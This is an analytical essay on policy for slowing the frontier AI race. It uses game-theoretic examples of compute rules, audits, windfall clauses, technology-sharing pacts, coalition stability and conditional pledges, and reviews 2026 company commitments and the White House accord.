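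If productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level, a lab can keep both promises by spending a year on safety alone and then developing at the original pace. Its stock of chips has quadrupled by then, so repeating the original research takes an eighth of its compute instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69%, this leaves an 8% risk. Customers get nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The method a lab uses to meet a ceiling can therefore matter more than the ceiling itself.

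### Obeying the letter of a rule

Gan assumes that the lab follows the rules. A real company would look for ways to satisfy them while slowing down as little as possible.

Under either kind of floor, a developer could relabel capability work as safety research, and inspectors would struggle to object because some experiments serve both purposes. It could also buy more chips, since the floors limit shares, not amounts. During a pause that allows safety research, it could choose safety projects that also make its models more capable. In a version of the model where a fifth of safety compute advances capability, the pause lowers the risk by 49 percentage points instead of 55.

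If all compute has to serve customers, a company could count its own product teams as customers and use their work to prepare the next model. Under a research-model lag, which limits research to an older model, the company could run more copies of that model, or have engineers consult the newest one for "product support" and pass the ideas to its researchers. A risk ceiling gives the company a reason to choose lenient assessors and keep its most dangerous models out of their tests.

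Tighter definitions can close some of these gaps. But rules that require judging purpose will be harder to enforce than rules that require counting chips, and the most effective rules in the table depend heavily on judgments about purpose.

### Getting companies to tell the truth

A developer knows which tests it skipped and which warnings its staff raised. If the government sets the charge by asking developers how dangerous their projects are, every developer has a reason to claim that its project is safe.

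Audits can make honesty pay. Suppose a false report saves a company $30 billion in charges, and an audit that exposes the lie makes it pay those charges plus a fine $F$. If the chance of an audit is $a$, honesty pays when

$$a(30 + F) \ge 30.$$

To deter a developer, a fine of $60 billion requires a one-in-three chance of an audit, while a fine of $270 billion requires only a one-in-ten chance. But the higher fine doesn't deter a developer that can't pay it, so the limit on liability also limits how far the government can reduce audits.

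The government can also learn how careful companies are from the choices they make. Suppose it offers each company a slow schedule or a fast one worth an extra $10 billion. Choosing the fast one requires a $100 billion deposit, which the company forfeits after a serious accident. A careful company with a 2% chance of an accident expects to lose $2 billion and picks the fast schedule, while a reckless one with a 20% chance expects to lose $20 billion and picks the slow one. The government doesn't need to know which companies are reckless, but the companies do need to know their own risk. The deposit also does nothing about disasters after which money has no value.

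If a company that hides an accident has a 25% chance of being caught, and reporting it would lead to restrictions that cost the company 5, the penalty for hiding it must be more than 20 to make reporting the better choice. Making the restrictions harsher without raising the penalty encourages companies to hide accidents.

Auditors also need incentives to report faults. An auditor whom the developer chooses and pays may lose future business by doing so. The government can remove that pressure by assigning auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers. The accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes outside auditors, but *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* notes that it doesn't require them to publish their results.

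An independent auditor may still be careless. Say a thorough audit costs $1 million more than a superficial one that would miss any serious fault. If one system in five has such a fault and the government rechecks one audit in ten, the penalty for missing a fault must be at least $50 million. If the government instead plants a known fault in one system in ten, a penalty of $10 million is enough. Auditors who face penalties only for missing faults will report trivial ones to protect themselves, so the government should also test them on systems it knows to be sound.

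### When penalties go too far

Penalizing every unsafe act can be a mistake if the act does little harm. In Han's short race, where unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, two safe developers earn 1 each and two unsafe developers earn $1.5(1-p)$ each, where $p$ is their risk of losing everything. At $p = 0.1$, the unsafe developers earn 1.35 each, so a penalty that forces both to be safe lowers each developer's payoff by 0.35. At $p = 0.5$, they earn only 0.75 each, so the same penalty would leave both better off.

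A regulator that knew $p$ could choose to punish unsafe work only when the risk was high. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, doubt that a regulator would know $p$ in time. The effects of a technology are hard to predict early on, and by the time they are clear the technology may be hard to control.

One proposal lets developers choose whether to make a binding promise of safety, and sanctions only those who break it. A developer willing to make the promise works safely if its rival makes it too, and unsafely otherwise. Refusing leads to an unsafe race worth $1.5(1-p)$, while a promise that both make and keep is worth 1. Promising is better when $p$ is above one third, which is also when the two developers are jointly better off being safe. The regulator doesn't need to know $p$, because the developers'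 choice depends on it.

The sanction has to stop developers who promise and then cheat. At $p = 0.5$, a cheat would earn 1.5 by beating its safe rival to the prize. In one of the paper's examples, the sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the safe developer, at a speed of 1, wins. If the safe developer has to impose the sanction itself, the result depends on how much speed it gives up to do so. It still wins if it slows to 0.7, but it loses to the cheat if it gives up all its speed. An outside institution could impose the sanction without slowing the safe developer.

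Han and colleagues report that such commitments, with sanctions by either peers or an institution, lead to the socially better outcome throughout the short race. Their measure of social benefit again counts only the developers' earnings. At $p = 0.1$, the two developers together gain 0.7 from being unsafe. If their work imposed an expected harm of more than 0.7 on the public, a penalty for everyone would be right, and developers could avoid it if they were free to refuse the commitment. Voluntary commitments therefore suit risks that fall mainly on the developers who take them.

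### How a domestic rule can raise the risk worldwide

A government's rules stop at its border. Suppose the follower in Gan's model of two countries keeps racing, with safety research half as productive as the leader's. If the follower is left out, a risk ceiling lowers the catastrophe risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65%, and a research-model lag lowers it to 68%. With the follower included, both rules raise the global risk:

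| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first to finish ends the danger | Part that comes from the follower | Global risk if both projects run to completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13% | 99% |
| Risk ceiling | 97% | 47% | 99% |
| Research-model lag | 87% | 36% | 97% |
| 12-month pause, all compute for customers | 71% | 18% | 96% |
| Safety floor | 57% | 16% | 99% |
| Compute floors (5% research, 25% safety) | 41% | 31% | 86% |
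| 12-month pause with safety | 29% | 10% | 94% |

At full speed, the leader finishes before the follower has spent long at the most dangerous levels of capability. A ceiling or a lag slows the leader just before the finish. This gives the follower time to almost catch up, and it develops highly capable AI without such a rule and with less safety knowledge. Under the ceiling, the leader's contribution to global risk falls from 67% to 49%, but the follower's rises by more.

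A safety floor avoids this because it takes compute from customers and leaves the leader's dates unchanged. Compute floors and an early pause with safety research slow the leader, but they also build safety knowledge before the most dangerous stage. But the floors can be too strict. If the leader cuts research to 0.85% of compute, it takes 47 months to finish and barely stays ahead, and the global risk is 67%, nearly all of it from the follower.

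The ceiling and the lag raise the risk only if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's project. If it can't, they don't raise the risk, because the race is already almost certain to end in catastrophe. In that case, no rule in the table brings the global risk below 86%, and a safety floor barely lowers it.

Making the follower safer helps in that case. With compute floors that leave 7.7% for research, the risk is 90% if both projects run to completion, but falls to 35% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety. The AI Futures Project's version of compute floors would require labs to publish their safety research, which would at least make it available to a follower willing to use it.

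## Sharing technology and gains so that losing matters less

Taxes and penalties slow a race by making it expensive to move fast. Developers can also agree to make losing less harmful, so that whoever is behind has less reason to cut back on safety to catch up.

### What a promised share can do

In Armstrong's model, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Take the earlier example of a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader's AI works, the leader gets 1 and the runner-up gets 0.5. Suppose both promise before the race that the winner will hand $x$ to the loser. Enmity is the fraction of the winner's payoff that the loser misses out on, so it falls to

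$$1 - \frac{0.5 + x}{1 - x} = \frac{0.5 - 2x}{1 - x}.$$

| Winner hands over | Enmity | Leader's safety | Leader expects | Runner-up expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A tenth | 0.33 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| A sixth | 0.2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| A quarter | 0 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The leader more than doubles its expected winnings by promising to share a sixth of them, because it no longer has to take risks to stay in front. Sharing more than a sixth adds no safety and only moves money from the leader to the runner-up. If the share exceeded a quarter, a competitor would gain more by losing than by winning.

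Close rivals have to share almost equally. With a lead of 0.02, full safety requires the winner to hand over 24%. If the rivals are exactly level, the formula gives zero safety for any enmity above zero, so only an equal split works.

Money also can't make up for everything a loser cares about. Suppose 0.3 of the 0.5 gap between winner and loser is military power or prestige, which the winner can't hand over. The other 0.2 is money, so transferring 0.1 makes the two equally rich, but the risk of disaster is still 40%. To lower it further, the winner would have to make the loser richer than itself.

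### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and five co-authors proposed a windfall clause, under which an AI company commits in advance to donating a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. They mainly wanted to distribute wealth fairly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the clause to Armstrong's model to test whether it would also make the race safer.

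Let $\tau$ be the share of the winnings that the winner donates, and $v$ the value that firms place on a donated dollar compared with a dollar of profit. (Bova and colleagues use $1-v$, which they call donation enmity.) Enmity then falls from $e$ to

$$e \times \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau(1-v)}.$$

If firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents, the leader in the example above reaches full safety with a pledge of 65%. That is far more than the sixth it would have to pay its rival directly, but the leader ends up slightly better off (0.87 against 0.83) because it values what the donations achieve. If firms saw no value in the causes, the clause would have no effect on safety, so the choice of causes matters as well as the size of the pledge.

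Firms that sign a sharing clause before anyone knows who will lead can't tell how close the race will be, so only a clause that pledges all winnings guarantees full safety. Winner and loser then both get $v$, and no firm gains by cutting corners. A firm is willing to sign if $v$ is at least what it would expect from the race without a clause. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm gives up its winnings alone.

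The table applies the paper's formulas to races in which capabilities vary between 0 and 2 and become public after the firms sign. The last column assumes that firms value a donated dollar at 80 cents.

| Firms | Enmity | Risk of disaster without a clause | Firms sign if a donated dollar is worth at least | Chance that the leader later prefers no clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 23% | 58 cents | 64% |
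| 5 | 0.5 | 45% | 33 cents | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 42% | 29 cents | 36% |
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 7 cents | 8% |

Firms are most willing to sign when the race is most dangerous, because they then have little to lose. Bova and colleagues also conclude that firms would rarely want to withdraw once they learn their position in the race, but the last column doesn't support that for the milder races. A leader that turns out to be far ahead could be careful and still win, so the clause would mostly hurt it.

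This harms safety less than one might expect, because in these examples the leader wants to leave only if the risk without the clause would be below 20%. The clause therefore stays in place in the most dangerous races, though good causes lose the money when the leader leaves.

Firms that wait until the lead is known can tailor the pledge to it. If the leader would otherwise choose a safety of 0.4, a suitable pledge exists as long as the leader values a donated dollar at 29 cents or more, and the leader prefers the smallest pledge that brings full safety. A leader that is already fully safe has no reason to sign.

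O'Keefe and his co-authors also argued that signing early has a low expected cost because windfall profits are unlikely. That argument weakens as such profits seem more likely.

### Trading knowledge for restraint

Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the nuclear powers promised to help them with peaceful nuclear technology. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the agency that inspects civilian nuclear programmes, Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager ask whether rivals in a technology race could make a similar bargain. The follower would give up one dangerous line of work, and the leader would share other discoveries in exchange.

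They find that this pact can be self-enforcing when the leader can't credibly promise to pay the follower to stay out. If the leader pays everything at the start, the follower can take the money and race anyway. Paying at the end of each year fails for a different reason. Suppose the follower is two years behind, falls another year behind for each year it stays out, and can't catch up once it is four years behind.

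- When it is three years behind, one more year of restraint would leave it unable to race. The leader would then have no reason to pay, so the follower races instead.
- The leader can foresee this. At the end of the first year, it won't pay for restraint that is about to end whatever it does.
- The follower can foresee that too, so it races from the start.

Sharing knowledge avoids this problem because the follower doesn't fall further behind. If the leader hands over a year's worth of older discoveries each year, the follower stays two years behind and can still resume racing. The leader faces the same choice every year, so if sharing was worthwhile the first time, it remains worthwhile. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, likewise observes that rewards work best when they are ongoing and depend on good behaviour.

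### Why the gap has to be in a middle range

Stafford and Trager find that when being first is very valuable, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. A simple example shows how both limits arise.

Say that winning is worth 10 to either side. Sharing costs the leader 2 in lost commercial advantage, while accidents caused by a racing follower would cost it 1. The shared knowledge is worth 3 to the follower. If the follower races, it wins with probability $p$, and its discoveries along the way just pay for its research. The leader is willing to share if

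$$10 - 2 \ge 10(1-p) - 1, \quad \text{that is, if } p \ge 0.1,$$

and the follower accepts if

$$3 \ge 10p, \quad \text{that is, if } p \le 0.3.$$

The leader won't share anything with a follower that has a 5% chance of winning, because the threat is too small, and a follower with a 40% chance would rather try to win. If the prize doubles to 20, the follower has to be further behind for both to agree, with a chance of winning between 5% and 15%. The lower limit disappears if the leader would lose at least as much from the accidents as from sharing.

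Stafford and Trager also find that neither side needs perfect monitoring. In the example, a follower with a 20% chance of winning an open race gets 3 from the pact and 2 from racing. Suppose a secret project would give it a 5% chance of winning, worth another 0.5, but exposure would end the pact and return it to the open race. A one-in-three chance of exposure is then enough to deter it. This assumes that a secret project is much weaker than an open one.

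### Can AI knowledge be divided?

The bargain requires separating the knowledge the leader shares from the work the follower gives up. Nuclear technology allows this only imperfectly. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* notes a robust debate about whether the non-proliferation regime has done more harm than good.

The separation is harder for AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, consider proposals for an "IAEA for AI" fundamentally flawed when applied to the large general models that most AI products run on. Nuclear plants are a small, separate part of the economy, and inspecting them reveals little about the rest of a country's armed forces. General AI models, however, are used for both civilian and military work. A better method for training a medical assistant may also help train the system that the follower promised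 not to build.

Governments can deliberately make some military technologies easier to distinguish from civilian ones. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of rockets. Nuclear missiles and space launchers were deployed in similar ways at first, but by the 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos while the launchers stood above ground and ran on liquid fuel. In AI, safety knowledge is probably the best candidate for sharing, since the leader also benefits when a rival's systems are safe, though some of that knowledge would also make models more capable.

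*Output Insecurity and Ownership Disputes as Barriers to Technology Diffusion* (2022) models a leader and a follower who both spend on arms, and finds that the leader might refuse to share a general-purpose technology. It also finds that countries' preferences depend on how far apart they start.

In Armstrong's formula, promising a share of the gains lowers enmity, whereas sharing technology can shrink the lead. If a pact halved the lead and then collapsed, the leader in a close race would choose half as much safety as before. The pact therefore has to keep the lead roughly constant, both to preserve the follower's threat and to limit the damage if the pact fails. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed* found that a smaller lead can also lower the risk between strong adversaries.

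### Building it together

Rivals could also stop competing and work on one project. OpenAI promised something close to this in its 2018 Charter, according to the text in ETO AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

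This promise would be hard to keep for the same reason as an agreement on full safety in Armstrong's model. The more careful the leader is, the more the runner-up gains by overtaking it, and the promise covers only careful leaders. In the example above, a guaranteed sixth of the winnings would remove the temptation to overtake, but the published promise doesn't mention any share for OpenAI.

OpenAI also decides for itself which rivals qualify, and its commitments have changed over time. In April 2026 it published new principles that don't mention stepping aside, according to index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*. Omitting the promise isn't the same as withdrawing it, but rivals can hardly rely on it now. In *Our principles*, OpenAI says it will be open about when and why its principles change, which The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines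 five principles that double as justification* interprets as reserving the right to change course. The company had already rewritten its mission statement six times in nine years (Gioino, 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*), and it dropped the word "safely" when it restructured as a for-profit business.

A single international project would be a much larger step. The closest precedent is the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed that an international authority control dangerous atomic work everywhere. *International control of powerful technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) finds that such radical schemes can win broad support when a technology threatens everyone's existence. But that support didn't produce an agreement. The United States wanted controls in place before it gave up its bombs, and the Soviet Union wanted the bombs gone first. Countries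 with unequal AI programmes would face the same dispute over who hands over what, and when.

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", in which leading states and companies would adopt common standards to make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through separate hardware or technical markers. Companies might join to win government contracts and keep access to valuable markets.

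| Arrangement | Who controls deployment | How members divide the gains | What stops a second project |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2018 promise | The project it assists | Not specified | Only OpenAI's own word |
| Single international project | A joint authority | By treaty, agreed in advance | Inspections, and the threat of exclusion |
| AI cartel | Each member, within common standards | No shared gains | Nothing, since members keep their own projects |

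Only the single project would end the race among its members. It would also simplify inspection, because any large training run outside the project would be a violation. But members would learn the same methods, so one that left could start near the frontier. If the project broke up, its former members would be almost level, and in Armstrong's model competitors take the fewest precautions when they are almost level. A cartel avoids this risk because it doesn't pool research, but it leaves the winner's advantage as large as before. It would help a pause mainly by making military programmes easier to see.

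A project can be useful without including every rival. Mueller suggests that a group of countries without China might still reassure Beijing if America's allies seemed likely to restrain the United States.

### Holding the winner to its promise

All these arrangements depend on the winner giving something up after it has won, when it may be too powerful for anyone to compel. Bova and colleagues raise this problem for the windfall clause, noting that the winner might be able to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Their model nevertheless assumes that the winner pays.

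A developer decides how careful to be based on what it expects to receive, so doubt about whether the winner will share its gains weakens the promise even before anyone has won. If both sides think the winner will keep its promise only half the time, promising a third of the gains has the same effect as guaranteeing a sixth. Promising more to make up for this doubt also makes the winner more tempted to break the promise.

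A winner that cares mostly about wealth may not mind sharing it. Suppose satisfaction grows with the natural logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling adds the same amount. A thousandfold gain in wealth then raises satisfaction by 6.9, and giving away a tenth of the result lowers it by only 0.1. The same reasoning doesn't apply to power. A winner might gladly give a rival a tenth of its income but not a tenth of its military strength, because the rival could use that strength against it.

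**Shares held in advance.** Two companies could each give the other a sixth of their shares before the race. The loser would then already own part of the winner, and to break the deal the winner would have to take those shares back rather than just fail to pay. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, its nonprofit received a 26% stake and the right to more shares if the company's value rose more than tenfold. This gives the nonprofit an advance claim on extreme gains, but it doesn't compensate any rival.

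Shares depend on courts and governments that can still enforce ownership, so they work better between companies in one country than between states. Managers can also spend profits instead of paying dividends, or issue new shares that dilute old ones. And a winner could move its most valuable work outside the company.

**Joint control of compute.** Suppose the winner's AI earns 100 a year, the winner owes a sixth of that to the loser, and the loser controls half of the data centres that run the AI. If the winner stops paying, the loser switches its half off, and the winner loses 50 a year until it can build replacements. If the winner values each year's earnings at 0.9 times the previous year's, and we ignore the cost of the replacements, it will keep paying only if they would take about four years or more to build. If it had promised half its earnings, the threat of a switch-off alone would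 never be enough, because the winner would save 50 a year permanently and lose 50 a year only until the replacements were ready. Joint control therefore protects modest shares better than equal ones, and it fails if more efficient AI lets the winner run everything on its own half.

Under **staged deployment with vetoes**, the parties would release more powerful systems one step at a time, and each step would need everyone's consent. If the winner kept the gains from one stage, the others would veto the next. This works as long as the next stage is worth more to the winner than what it could keep by cheating now, and the winner can't run the next system without consent. It doesn't protect sharing at the last stage, or at any stage where the system makes its owner impossible to resist. A follower that foresaw such a stage would veto it. Vetoes also let each party hold out for a larger share.

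It is easier to drop a promise before it falls due than to break it afterwards. For years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft said that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once artificial general intelligence existed. The clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026, according to Willison (2026), who traced its wording over time. Two companies can change any contract between themselves, so a promise meant to benefit rivals or the public is safer if those beneficiaries are parties to it and can refuse to cancel it.

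Technology-sharing pacts partly avoid the problem because the follower receives its benefits before the race ends. But the follower also gives up its chance of winning, so those benefits have to compensate it for whatever the winner does afterwards.

### A pause and a division of gains depend on each other

A secure share of the gains can protect a pause by making a breakout less attractive. In Gan's example, a country that breaks out takes all the control over the technology, worth 4, and expects a total of 3.2, against 2.5 from keeping to the pause. If its rival has already secured a share $y$ of that control, a breakout is worth only

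$$0.8(5 - 4y) - 0.8.$$

| Share the victim keeps | Value of a successful breakout | Would the victim restart its programme? | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.20 | Yes | 32% |
| 10% | 2.88 | Yes | 20% |
| 15% | 2.72 | No | No detection is enough |
| 25% | 2.40 | No | None |

A small share helps, and a share above about 22% removes the temptation to cheat without any monitoring. Shares in between can make things worse. A victim with a 15% share expects a payoff of 1.08 if it waits and 1.0 if it restarts, so it waits. The cheat knows this and can break out without facing a response. These figures depend on Gan's assumed values, but the danger is more general, because a share that makes losing less bad also gives the victim less reason to fight back.

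Each country's share of the gains must be held where its rival can't withhold it, because a rival that has just broken a pause is unlikely to honour a promise to pay. A race leaves little time to set up joint data centres or transfer ownership. A pause gives the countries time to do this before either has won.

A pause also keeps the parties' bargaining positions fairly stable if the gap between them stays the same, so terms that suit both at the start are likely to suit them a year later. Once the leader pulls ahead again, it has less reason to offer anything. The parties therefore need to agree on how to divide the gains before setting a date to resume.

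## Who must join, and pledges that depend on others joining

Most of the deals described so far have two parties, but a real agreement would need several companies and at least two states. Each would benefit if the others slowed down, so each may prefer to stay out of the agreement while the others slow down.

### How large a group holds together

Economists have studied this problem in pollution treaties, where countries that don't sign still enjoy the cleaner air. They call a group of signatories stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Scott Barrett, 1998) works out how large such a group can be.

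Suppose there are ten parties. Each one that restrains itself gives every party, itself included, a benefit of 1, but loses 2.5 by doing so. No party restrains itself alone, because it would lose 2.5 to gain 1. The members of an agreement decide together. If all $k$ members restrain themselves, each gets a net benefit of $k - 2.5$, so they do it only if there are at least three of them.

| Members | Each member gets | What happens if one leaves |
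|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | The other two stop, and the one that left gets 0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | The other three carry on, and the one that left gets 3 |
| 10 | 7.5 | The other nine carry on, and the one that left gets 9 |

Only a group of three is stable. An outsider gets 3 while three members hold back, but would get 1.5 if it joined them. Every member keeps its word in this version of the model, so the agreement stays small only because larger groups fail the participation condition.

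The stable group has three members whether there are ten parties or fifty. Ten parties together get 30% of what full cooperation would bring them, while fifty get only 6%.

In general, the stable number is the smallest whole number above the cost of restraint divided by its benefit. If restraint cost 9.5, all ten parties would join, but each would gain only 0.5. Barrett concludes that large groups are stable only when there is little to gain. But Eichner and Pethig find in *Self-enforcing environmental agreements and international trade* that stable groups may be much larger if countries trade with each other and the signatories act first.

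### Requiring everyone to join

One remedy is a clause under which nobody is bound until all ten have signed. Each party then gets 7.5 if it signs and nothing if it refuses and the agreement lapses. But if one refuses, the other nine can still get 6.5 each by going ahead, so they would rather drop the clause than abandon the agreement, and the one that refused gets 9. A party that foresees this won't sign. The clause works only if the others really would abandon the agreement, so in this example it works for no more than three parties.

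The same limit applies to punishing a cheat. In Barrett's repeated version, the other members stop holding back for one round while the cheat makes amends. With three parties, the two punishers get 1 each in that round instead of the usual 0.5, so they are willing to punish. With ten, the nine punishers get 1 each instead of 7.5, so they would rather forgive the cheat at once.

Barrett also argues that an agreement that can keep its members from leaving needs no further enforcement to make them comply, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. This is too optimistic for AI, because a company that cheats in secret gets a head start, whereas leaving openly would warn its rivals.

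Penalties for outsiders can make the group larger. In the example, all ten parties would join if the penalty for staying out exceeded 1.5, provided that at least three expected each other to sign. According to Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the threat of trade sanctions increased membership of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The threat was credible because members worried that production would move to countries outside the treaty, so restricting trade with those countries was in members' own interest. The treaty also compensated poorer countries for the cost of complying. Members of an AI agreement could likewise deny outsiders chips, rented computing power or customers, and offer them a share of the gains for joining.

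### How an AI race differs from pollution

A developer that keeps racing might win outright and leave those that held back with nothing, whereas cuts in pollution still bring benefits when another country keeps polluting.

This makes a partial agreement less useful, but it can add credibility to a clause that requires everyone to join. Suppose only four developers can build dangerous systems, and restraint is worth something only if all four hold back. With the same numbers, each gets 1.5 if they all do. If one refuses, the other three would each lose 2.5 by holding back and gain nothing, so they would go back to racing and everyone would get 0. All four therefore join, whereas only three would in the pollution example. This no longer holds if the developer that refuses can win before the others resume racing.

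The same reasoning counts against a company slowing down unconditionally. If its rivals know it will hold back whatever they do, they lose one reason to join it.

Environmental economists also worry about leakage, in which production moves to countries outside a treaty. Researchers, investment and chips could likewise move to developers outside an AI agreement. But followers also learn from what leaders publish and sell, so they have less to copy when the leaders stop, which can help an agreement. In Gan's example, a follower that is six months behind needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped.

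### Who has to be bound, and for how long

In an essay of 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is one chief executive's estimate of an upper limit, so the usual lead may be shorter. President Trump claims the US leads China by at least a year.

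If followers keep going at their present speed, Amodei's figures give a rough idea of who has to take part:

| Length of a complete pause | Who has to be bound |
|---|---|
| Six weeks | Perhaps only the company that pauses, if its lead is longer than that |
| A few months | The leading American companies |
| More than 6 to 12 months | Leading Chinese developers as well |
| Several years | Anyone who could get enough chips and staff |

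Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. If American companies worked at half speed and Chinese companies at full speed, a lead of 6 to 12 months would last 12 to 24 months.

Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more powerful model may help build its successors, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). If a new generation normally takes six months and the full wait is added to that, American companies would progress at two thirds to three quarters of their former speed, and Chinese developers would catch up after 18 to 48 months. Catching up would probably take longer, because American companies could do other work during the wait. A law that bound only American companies could therefore sustain a slowdown for a couple of years, but not indefinitely.

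Open-weight models make it harder to decide who must join. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run and modify it. Once thousands of people have copied a model, nobody can recall it, so these developers would have to join before they reached the level at which the others had stopped.

### Pledges that take effect together

A conditional pledge is a commitment that takes effect only if named others make or keep the same one. In an assurance contract, the parties sign a common text that binds nobody until enough of them have signed. Both remove the risk that one party holds back while the others do not.

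In the trust game from the beginning, each developer gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one holds back, it gets 1 and its rival gets 3. A developer that sees only a 40% chance of its rival holding back expects 2.2 from restraint and 2.4 from racing, so it races. If it signs a pledge that binds it only when the rival signs too, it has a 40% chance of getting 4 and otherwise gets 2. Its expected value is then 2.8, more than from either choice without the pledge.

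In a prisoner's dilemma, developers would sign such a pledge and then want to break it, so the pledge also needs penalties. The model of voluntary commitments by Han and colleagues includes developers that sign and then cheat, and others that work safely but leave punishing cheats to others. If every honest developer did this, cheating would go unpunished. An outside institution that imposes the penalties avoids this problem.

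Requiring fewer signatures makes an agreement more likely but may leave out the developer that matters most. If each of five developers is 80% likely to sign, and their decisions are independent, there is a 33% chance that all five sign and a 74% chance that at least four do.

Such a pledge needs three further things to work.

The signatories have to agree on a common trigger for stopping. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that frontier developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and it describes four versions of this scheme. In the weakest, developers pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the second, they agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In the third, one auditor tests all their models, and everyone pauses if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. The third version gives rivals the clearest common signal,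 but it also lets one developer's failure stop the whole industry, so careful companies may hesitate to join careless ones.

A company whose pledge depends on others joining needs proof that the trigger has been met and that the others have stopped, because their word alone gives it little protection against cheating. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that a power to stop which nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact." It calls for companies to name the person who can stop a project and to report whether anyone has tested that power under independent observation. A developer could do this before signing anything, and its rivals would then know whether its pledge meant much.

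**The agreement needs a rule for exit.** Members can't count on the pause lasting if any of them may leave at any time, but banning exit would leave honest members stuck while a cheat advances. A sensible compromise would release everyone immediately after a proven breach, and otherwise require notice. With 60 days' notice, the others could restart their own programmes before the departing member did. The signatories also need to agree on what ends the pause, such as a date or a safety test that everyone can pass.

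### What companies promised

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, regardless of what its rivals did. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, Anthropic revised that promise in February 2026 and by June was offering to slow down only if every rival did the same. The post calls this a pledge Anthropic would never have to keep, because some rival would always refuse.

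The criticism is fair if the condition covers every developer in the world. A page from Fudan University describes a proposal of this kind, under which well-resourced laboratories in several countries would all stop, subject to effective verification. The stated reason is that a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without making the world safer. That is a good reason to make a pledge conditional, but a pledge with such a broad condition is unlikely to take effect until it specifies the companies and the method of verification.

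*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July letter in which AI company employees asked the US government for help with pacing, didn't bind anyone. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune reported that its signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. Such common knowledge is useful in a trust game, where a developer may race only because it doesn't know that its rivals would also rather hold back. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

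On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. But their leaders committed to much less than they endorsed. As Rosenbacke and colleagues recount, Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," and Demis Hassabis said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

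Altman's promise is the clearest case of one company matching another's. It also required little sacrifice, since evaluators don't slow anything down by themselves. They could later provide the proof that a joint pause requires, if they are allowed to tell the other companies what they find.

### The White House accord

On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Its commitments are voluntary, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. On 3 December the companies and the government set dates for them, listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

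| Date | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates let outsiders check whether a company has done what it promised, which the September endorsements did not. But none of these steps limits how fast anyone develops AI, and the last one is only an aim.

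Barrett's work on treaties offers one explanation for why all six signed. He describes agreements that everyone joins because they require little, so parties free ride by making weak commitments instead of staying out. Such an agreement can still be a useful start if its members add to it, but stricter terms may drive some of them away.

### Slowing down alone

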